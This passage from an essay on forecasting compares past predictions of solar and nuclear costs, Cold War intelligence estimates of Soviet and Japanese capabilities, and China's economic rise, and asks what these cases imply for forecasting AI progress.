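| 20 years | 4.5 | 2.7 | 2.3 |

Farmer and Lafond backtested the model on 53 technologies, from transistors to beer. They made 6,391 forecasts, each using six years of cost data to predict costs up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula implies, but squared errors were about twice as large as it predicts because years of unusually fast progress tend to follow one another. A version of the model that allows for such runs matched the errors well.

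Farmer and Lafond found no significant bias in either direction when they forecast progress up to 11 years ahead by extending the past trend. At longer horizons, where there were fewer data, actual progress was slightly slower than forecast, so the forecasts did not lag behind it.

This result excludes 13 of the 66 technologies the researchers began with, including nuclear power, because those 13 showed no statistically significant fall in cost over the full record. A forecaster early in a technology's history would have had to guess which group it belonged to.

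### Solar power

Official projections of solar power did much worse than this simple method. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, publishes scenarios for each energy source in its annual *World Energy Outlook*. Several of the solar figures come from Energi og Klima's *Why IEA still misses out on the solar expansion*, pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018) and a later pv magazine column by Lopez, Keiner and Breyer of LUT University in Finland. The last row comes from Solarserver's *IEA erwartet Zubau der Photovoltaik bis 2031 um 3.600 Gigawatt* (2026).

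| IEA publication | New solar capacity per year |
|---|---|
| 2015 outlook, central scenario | 34 GW on average |
| 2018 outlook, central scenario | Declining to 90 GW by 2035 |
| 2022 outlook, net-zero scenario | Peak of 657 GW in 2040 |
| *Actual installations, 2024* | *593 GW* |
| November 2026 forecast | About 600 GW on average, 2026–2031 |

In 2024 the world installed 17 times as much solar capacity as the yearly average in the 2015 scenario. That came within about 10 percent of the peak for yearly installations in the net-zero scenario, which describes an all-out effort against climate change and reaches that peak 16 years later.

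The Dutch researcher Auke Hoekstra made this pattern famous with a chart that he updated each year. Koomey explains the chart in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections in the International Energy Agency's World Energy Outlook*. Each year the IEA raised its starting point to match the latest installations, but assumed that yearly additions would stop growing and stay at about that level.

Koomey points out that this contradicts how mass-produced goods behave. The cost of solar panels has fallen by 20 to 25 percent with each doubling of cumulative production. If the world started with 500 GW of solar capacity and added a constant 100 GW a year for 20 years, the total would grow fivefold, or 2.3 doublings, and costs would fall by 40 to 49 percent. A price drop that large would probably increase annual sales. Koomey suspects that the IEA's model contained arbitrary limits on how much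 solar power a grid could absorb. He and his colleagues had found similar limits on wind power in a US government model.

The models used to advise on climate policy similarly underestimated how fast solar costs would fall. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) collected 2,905 projections of the annual fall in the cost of solar systems between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6 percent and none reached 6 percent, but costs fell by 15 percent a year. Over ten years, that is a total fall of 80 percent, compared with 23 percent at the average projected rate. Only nine modelling teams produced these projections, so they are closer to nine independent forecasts than to 2,905.

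Way and colleagues attribute much of the error to limits that modellers placed on solar. Many of these models calculate the cheapest energy system on the assumption that the future is known perfectly. If solar gets cheaper as people build more of it, such a model may show an implausibly fast switch to solar. To prevent this, modellers capped the speed of construction and set floors below which costs could never fall. Actual costs have repeatedly fallen below those floors. Each limit may have seemed prudent, but they all made solar look more expensive or slower to spread, so their errors could not cancel out.

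The IEA defends its scenarios as showing what would follow from certain policies, not as predictions. Its 2024 outlook says so explicitly, according to Evans and Viisainen (2024) in *Solar surge will send coal power tumbling by 2030, IEA data reveals*. The distinction is valid, because a scenario that assumes no new policies can't be faulted for missing a new subsidy. Pielke replies in *Hits and Misses* that a scenario still has to be plausible to be of any practical use.

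The defence also doesn't cover the IEA's separate series on renewable energy, which the agency does call forecasts and which was also too low. Carbon Brief's *'Exceptional new normal'* (2021) reports that in spring 2021 the agency expected nearly 40 percent more new renewable capacity for that year than it had a year before. *IEA's renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after 'largest ever' revision* (Gabbatiss, 2022) reports that by December 2022 its forecast of growth in renewables was 76 percent higher than two years earlier. Some of this was a fair response to news, since the 2020 forecast had allowed for pandemic damage that mostly didn't happen, and governments introduced new policies in 2022. But the IEA also acknowledged that some of its expectations had been too pessimistic, and in China more projects than it expected were going ahead without subsidies. At least part of the repeated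 upward revisions therefore looks like a lag rather than a response to news.

Lopez, Keiner and Breyer reviewed all of the agency's outlooks from 1993 to 2022 and found the projections of total energy demand largely accurate. Demand changes slowly, so assuming little change works well for it, even though the same assumption failed for solar.

The IEA's newest forecast is flat again, at about the 2024 level, although the IEA and the LUT researchers may measure capacity differently. This time the agency has a specific reason, since it expects policy changes in China to reduce the country's share of new renewable capacity. Lopez, Keiner and Breyer expect the world to reach 1,000 GW a year by 2030. They have long argued for an energy system run entirely on renewables, so their forecast may be too high.

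### Nuclear power

Nuclear power was first underestimated, then overestimated. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". Enrico Fermi's team ran the first reactor nine years later, and the first commercial plant opened in 1956. By then Lewis Strauss, the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission, had spoken of electricity "too cheap to meter".

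Farmer and Lafond report that for several decades, forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by roughly a factor of three. Over the period they plot, the cost of nuclear electricity generally rose by a factor of two or three. They mention the forecasts only in passing, as an example of how expert opinion can be biased, and rely on an earlier study of a single country. Britain's new plant at Hinkley Point has also fallen behind schedule. When they wrote, it was due to open in 2023, and it is still under construction.

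The average solar projection for 2020 was too high by a factor of 3.9, and the nuclear forecasts were too low by a factor of about three. In both cases the experts shared an assumption that was wrong for years, so asking more experts would not have helped.

According to Way and colleagues, nuclear energy expanded in the 1970s about as fast as solar and wind have recently, and then levelled off. A forecaster who extrapolated that growth would have badly overestimated nuclear power. The clearest difference between nuclear and solar power was in cost, which rose for reactors and fell steadily for solar panels.

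### What separates the two, and where AI fits

A common explanation is that solar panels are small, identical products made by the million, so engineers can constantly improve the next batch. A reactor, by contrast, is a huge construction project, and a country may build only a few of each design.

Farmer and Lafond's data support this only in part. Transistors improved at about 40 percent a year, which fits. But geothermal electricity, whose plants also have to be built on site, got cheaper by about 5 percent a year, while mass-produced electric cookers got cheaper by only 2 percent. Mass production seems to help, but it doesn't guarantee fast progress, and technologies built on site can still improve.

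Regulation may also explain part of the cost increase. Farmer and Lafond note that the expense of making electricity cleaner and safer has affected the prices of coal and nuclear power. Some of the increase therefore paid for a safer product. A cost series alone can't show how much came from safety rules and how much from poorly managed construction, though the difference matters a great deal for policy.

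For a forecaster, the past trend in costs may be more useful than any of these explanations. Way and colleagues divide technologies into a small group whose costs fall exponentially and a large majority whose costs stay roughly constant after inflation. Carbon capture is in the majority. Its costs haven't fallen in 50 years of commercial use, which fits the forecasting tournament's overestimate of carbon removal. But the division isn't a guarantee, because the same tournament's forecasters also expected hydrogen to get cheap too soon, even though Way and colleagues put the electrolysers that make green hydrogen in the improving group.

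AI models have much in common with solar panels. Developers can copy a trained model at almost no cost and release a better one within months, and the chips it runs on are mass-produced. The computing needed for a given level of performance has fallen steeply for years. But data centres and their power supplies are construction projects, and a driverless car or a medical system needs approval from regulators. This suggests that forecasters are more likely to underestimate what AI can do on a computer and to overestimate how soon it will drive people around, which is roughly what happened. It doesn't explain why they also underestimated AI companies' revenue.

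The comparison doesn't show what would happen if investment in AI stopped growing. Forecasters can assume that costs fall by a fixed percentage each year (Moore's law) or with each doubling of cumulative production (Wright's law). Way and colleagues explain that the two are hard to tell apart while production grows exponentially, and that they have been about equally accurate in backtests. They give very different forecasts once growth slows, because under Wright's law progress slows with it. Spending on AI has grown so steadily that we can't yet tell which assumption is better for AI.

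Faster progress also brings larger forecast errors. Across Farmer and Lafond's technologies, the yearly noise *K* was about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the rate of improvement on a logarithmic scale. In the data that exposed the error in Biological Anchors, AI's algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, a rate of 1.1 on that scale and faster than anything in their sample. If the relationship still holds at that speed, *K* is about 0.86, and a three-year forecast based on a five-year record would typically be wrong by a factor of 6.5, or 1.7 years of progress, in either direction. Even an unbiased forecaster could therefore easily make a single forecast of AI efficiency that proves a year or two late.

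## What do misjudged rising powers show?

Intelligence agencies forecast what rival countries will be able to do, usually from partial evidence that the rival is trying to hide. American agencies record their joint judgements in documents called estimates. The government has declassified many from the Cold War, and those that give dates and numbers can be scored like any other forecast. American analysts made errors in opposite directions about the same secretive rival, the Soviet Union. In 1949 they expected its first atomic bomb almost four years later than it came. In 1960 they expected it to have at least 35 times as many long-range missile launchers by mid-1961 as it actually had.

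### Japan before 1904 and before 1941

Japan defeated Russia in the war of 1904–05, to the surprise of most Europeans. Russian intelligence in the Far East was weak, but *Pure Nonsense!* (2020), an archival study, describes one valuable find, publications by the Japanese ultranationalist society Kokuryūkai. War Minister Aleksei Kuropatkin saw them in 1901 and dismissed them as "pure nonsense". That suggests he didn't take Japan seriously. But a nationalist society's writings are better evidence of what some Japanese wanted than of how well Japan's army could fight, so he could have believed them and still misjudged the army's strength.

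The record before Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941 is much fuller. Pyke, in *Blinded by the Rising Sun?* (2016), studied American assessments of Japanese air and naval power from 1920 onwards. In the 1920s the American naval attaché could write to Japan's Navy Ministry to ask how many aircraft it had, and the ministry would answer. American reports correctly stated that Japan was then about six years behind the West in aviation and copied foreign designs.

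Access shrank in the 1930s and almost disappeared once Japan went to war with China in 1937. By then Japanese engineers were designing aircraft roughly as good as Western ones, but American reports still described them as copies. Pyke gives the example of the G3M bomber, a Japanese design. One report called it a copy of a German Junkers and another called it a Heinkel with Junkers parts, and the analysts did not consider that it might be original.

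The Navy made a more damaging mistake about torpedoes. In 1940 a Japanese informant told the American attaché about a torpedo that ran on compressed oxygen and had a longer range, higher speed and larger warhead than any other known torpedo. According to Cox's *Torpedo Versus Torpedo* (2017), the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance rejected the report because it thought oxygen was too dangerous to use and didn't believe Japan could have a better torpedo than the United States. The weapon could travel 22 nautical miles, while American ships usually fired theirs from within five. It later sank seven American cruisers and nine destroyers, and killed more than 3,100 sailors. The bureau was also wrong about its own torpedoes. It had never tested them with live warheads against a real target, and its main submarine model ran about ten feet too deep.

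Some early warnings about Japan's Zero fighter were put to use. In 1941 the Navy pilot John Thach worked out tactics against the fast new plane from reports sent from China, using matchsticks on his kitchen table to represent aircraft, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Captured Zero Fighters Yielded Intelligence for Allies* (2014). That spring the Chinese had shot down a Zero and compiled accurate data from the wreck. Warbird Forum's *Sussing out the 'Chengdu Zero'* reports that the Navy and the War Department both received the data and ignored it.

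Historians disagree about how much racism explains Western misjudgments of Japan. John Dower argued that contempt for the Japanese pervaded Western assessments. Later historians, including John Ferris and Thomas Mahnken, treat prejudice as one cause among several, and Pyke considers secrecy the main one. The timing supports him. Prejudice was hardly weaker in the 1920s, when the assessments were accurate, so it can't by itself explain why they got worse. It may still have done more harm once analysts had few facts to go on.

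The same analysts correctly judged that Japan lacked the industry, raw materials and trained pilots to win a long war against the United States. Whether Japan could win such a war was the question that mattered most to American planners.

### The Soviet atomic bomb

After the United States built the atomic bomb in 1945, American officials wanted to know how long their monopoly would last. War on the Rocks reports that Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, predicted 20 years, and that President Truman thought the Soviets would never get the bomb. The CIA's analysts were much closer, but their forecasts got worse as they worked on the problem. The dates below come from Steury's *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005) and Burr's (2009) collection of declassified documents.

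| Date of estimate | Forecast for the first Soviet bomb |
|---|---|
| October 1946 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| December 1947 | Doubtful before 1953, almost certainly not before 1951 |
| July 1948 | Most probably mid-1953, mid-1950 at the earliest |
| 24 August 1949 | Most probably mid-1953 |
| *29 August 1949* | *The Soviet Union tests a bomb* |
| 20 September 1949 | Most probably mid-1953 |

The last estimate appeared three weeks after the test and three days before Truman announced it. An American aircraft had already collected radioactive dust from the explosion, but the analysts who wrote the estimate had little contact with the scientists studying the dust.

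The analysts had almost no direct evidence, so they reasoned from the uranium supply. Prewar geological surveys showed little good ore in the Soviet Union, and Western governments had bought up the rich deposits elsewhere. But by 1946 the Soviets were mining usable low-grade ore in the Urals.

In early 1947, a source in Soviet-occupied Germany reported that a chemical works at Bitterfeld was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, when the United States made three to five tons a year. The only use for so much calcium of that purity was extracting uranium metal from ore, and the shipments implied production of up to 60 tons of uranium a month. At that rate, the 2,200 tons of reserves in the analysts' figures would last about three years. The analysts concluded that the project could not be so large, though they could as easily have concluded that the reserves were larger.

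The analysts also used American experience as a timetable. In June 1947 they assumed that the Soviets had at best a small test reactor, like the one the Americans had started in December 1942. The American project had needed 31 months to get from there to a bomb, so the analysts gave January 1950 as the earliest possible date for a Soviet one. The Soviets tested a bomb about four months before that, and the analysts had expected it to take years longer. The comparison left out the advantages of coming second. Soviet scientists knew that a bomb was possible, and they had a published American account of the project as well as spies inside it. Burr estimates that espionage saved the Soviets a year or two, so without it they would have tested a bomb in 1950 or 1951, still about two to three years before the date the CIA thought most probable.

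The CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told Congress that his agency had been wrong by only "a few months". He was apparently counting from mid-1950, which the July 1948 *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* had called "remotely possible". The committee's chairman then read out the estimate's most probable date. The forecast was wrong even by the director's measure, because the Soviet test came about ten months before mid-1950, the earliest date in the range.

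Inattention may have played a part too. Steury notes that the office responsible wrote about 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949, none of them devoted to the Soviet bomb. After the test, at least one forecast overestimated Soviet capability. In October 1949 Air Force intelligence judged that the Soviets could drop atomic bombs on the American Northwest, but even at the end of 1951 the Soviets had only a handful of usable weapons.

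### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could reach the United States from Soviet territory. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed in February 1959 that mass production had begun. Many Americans came to fear a "missile gap" in the Soviets' favour. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a declassified CIA history, compares the main estimate, approved in February 1960, with what analysts later established.

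| Launchers in | Actual number | Joint estimate | Air Force's own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The Soviets reached the level forecast for mid-1960 about two years late, and in mid-1963 they were still well short of the level forecast for mid-1961.

Analysts had seen signs that the programme was slow. A panel of outside experts had expected 20 to 30 test flights between November 1958 and July 1959, but by late August there had been only 15. The panel concluded that this was no crash programme, and the analysts accepted that in their estimate. But they still based their numbers on what one or two factories could produce, and they took continued testing of the first missile as a sign that the Soviets would deploy it widely. They didn't know that Soviet leaders had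 decided to build only a few of these cumbersome missiles and wait for a better design. In June 1959 a CIA paper had stated Khrushchev's claim of mass production as fact.

In early 1960 the CIA had not identified any Soviet ICBM launch sites in the field, but this was weak evidence of a small force because Americans could see so little of the country. By September 1961 they had good coverage of more than half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be. *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) cut the estimate of current launchers to between 10 and 25 and forecast 75 to 125 for mid-1963, when the actual number was 91. The Air Force disagreed and expected about 250.

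The Air Force stood to gain from a large Soviet threat because it ran America's bombers and ICBMs. *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) gives forecasts made a year earlier for mid-1961. The Army and Navy expected 50 missiles on launchers, the CIA 150 and the Air Force 200. Self-interest would produce that order. Yet the Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, were also too high by a factor of about 12. Self-interest may explain the fourfold difference between the services' forecasts, but not the larger error they shared.

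The next surprise was in the opposite direction. In March 1963, *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63* (1963) reported no sign that the Soviets were trying to match American numbers of intercontinental weapons. This may have been true at the time, but by October 1972 American analysts counted 1,527 Soviet ICBM launchers, more than the United States had.

### The size of the Soviet economy

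CIA director Allen Dulles warned Congress in 1959 that Soviet industry might keep growing by 8 or 9 percent a year and bring the country dangerously close to the United States by 1970. The next year the CIA forecast that Soviet output would grow by 80 percent in a decade, or about 6 percent a year. Growth then slowed suddenly, to about 4 percent a year in the early 1960s by one estimate.

These forecasts were too high, but the later controversy was mostly about the CIA's figures for the size of the Soviet economy. After the Soviet bloc began to fall apart, Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan accused the CIA of making the economy look three times as large as it was and of missing its decline. He wanted to abolish it. Many newspapers repeated the charge as fact.

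Trachtenberg, in *Assessing Soviet Economic Performance During the Cold War* (2018), agrees that the CIA's figures were probably too high but finds the evidence for a threefold error weak. The agency put Soviet output at 55 percent of America's in 1984. A third of that is 18 percent, which is hard to reconcile with the huge armed forces the Soviets maintained. Some Russian economists produced much lower figures than the CIA, but other economists have criticised their methods too.

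The charge that the CIA missed the Soviet economy's decline is wrong. The agency reported a sharp slowdown in January 1964, and *New York Times* headlines in 1977 and 1983 reported its forecasts of a slowdown and of stagnation. According to the CIA's review of its own record, 86 unclassified papers by its analysts on the Soviet economy appeared in congressional volumes between 1962 and 1987.

The dispute over the size of the Soviet economy is hard to settle partly because the answer depends on whose prices are used. Suppose America makes ten machines and ten tons of grain, and the Soviet Union makes two machines and eight tons of grain. At American prices, with a machine costing as much as a ton of grain, Soviet output is 50 percent of American output. At Soviet prices, with machines scarce and costing four times as much as a ton of grain, it is 32 percent. The CIA used the geometric mean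 of the two results, which here is 40 percent, but none of the three is the one true figure. The trend was clearer. By the CIA's figures, the Soviet economy had stopped catching up with America's by the late 1970s.

### When will China's economy pass America's?

Forecasters have both underestimated and overestimated the speed of China's rise. In 2003 the investment bank Goldman Sachs projected that China's economy would overtake America's in 2041. In 2007 it moved the date to 2027, and in 2022 to about 2035.

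The dates move so much because they depend on a small difference between growth rates. If China's economy is a share *s* of America's and gains on it at a continuous rate *g* per year, it needs ln(1/*s*)/*g* years to catch up. In 2003 the share was about one-seventh in dollars, so the 2041 date implied a gain of about 5 percent a year. Over the next seven years China gained about 15 percent a year and reached two-fifths of American output. It passed Japan in 2010, five years sooner than Goldman Sachs had projected. Someone who extended that trend would have expected China to pass America around 2016.

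Instead, China's share peaked at about three-quarters in 2021 and fell below two-thirds by 2024. To meet the 2027 date from there, it would again have had to gain about 15 percent a year, so that date was almost certainly too early. Whether 2041 was too late is still unknown.

Secrecy matters less here than in the military cases, because both governments publish figures for their economic output, though some economists doubt China's. The comparison depends more on which measure is used. A fall in China's currency shrinks its economy in dollars even if its factories produce as much as before. Adjusted for price differences between the two countries, China's economy passed that of the United States about a decade ago.

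### Why the errors went both ways

Secrecy made all the military forecasts worse, but whether they were too high or too low depended on what analysts used in place of the missing facts. They judged Japan by what had been true in the 1920s and the Soviet atomic bomb by the pace of the American project, so both forecasts lagged. They based their missile forecasts on Khrushchev's boasts and on what Soviet factories could build, so those were far too high.

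The agencies also confused ability with intention in their missile estimates. In January 1960 the American defence secretary, Thomas Gates, told Congress that the agencies had begun to forecast what the Soviets intended to build rather than what they could build. Intention was the right thing to forecast, but in their February estimate the agencies still assumed that Soviet leaders wanted a large force soon. The Soviets did eventually build one, with a later generation of missiles.

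New observations corrected these errors better than further analysis did. The bomb forecasts became more precise but less accurate over three years. Laboratory tests of air and rainwater samples then settled the question within about three weeks. The missile forecast improved once analysts had enough coverage to know where the launchers were. American crews learned the real range of the Japanese torpedo only after the Navy recovered intact examples in 1943.

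### Does the comparison hold for AI?

People who warn against an AI arms race often cite the missile gap, because it shows that countries can fear weapons their rivals don't have. The Soviet bomb supports the opposite warning, that countries can underestimate their rivals, just as well. Without a count of how often such estimates were too high or too low, neither case shows which error is more likely next time.

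No such count exists, and famous cases can't substitute for it, because historians and politicians return mostly to the failures. The September 1961 estimate is famous for its ICBM figures. Hardly anyone mentions that the new evidence also confirmed the agencies' earlier figure of about 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within range of Europe. A fair test would draw declassified estimates at random, keep those that give a date and a number, and score every one it keeps.

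AI companies also have different incentives from governments. The Soviet government exaggerated its missile force but kept its first atomic test secret, partly to avoid speeding up the American programme. AI companies have reasons to hide their capabilities from competitors and to exaggerate them to customers and investors. Unlike a government with a secret weapon, though, they sell most of their products to the public, so outsiders can test them. Models that a company keeps to itself are more like secret weapons and may be even harder to check, because an aircraft or satellite can photograph a launch site, but software leaves much less to see from outside.

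Errors of similar size can also have different causes. In July 1948 the CIA judged that the most probable date for the first Soviet atomic bomb was five years away. The Soviets tested one in 14 months, or 23 percent of that time. The Hypermind forecasters did about equally badly on the MATH benchmark, but they had almost no trend to work from, and more data might have helped them. The CIA already had reports of the calcium shipments, but it explained them away instead of taking them seriously.
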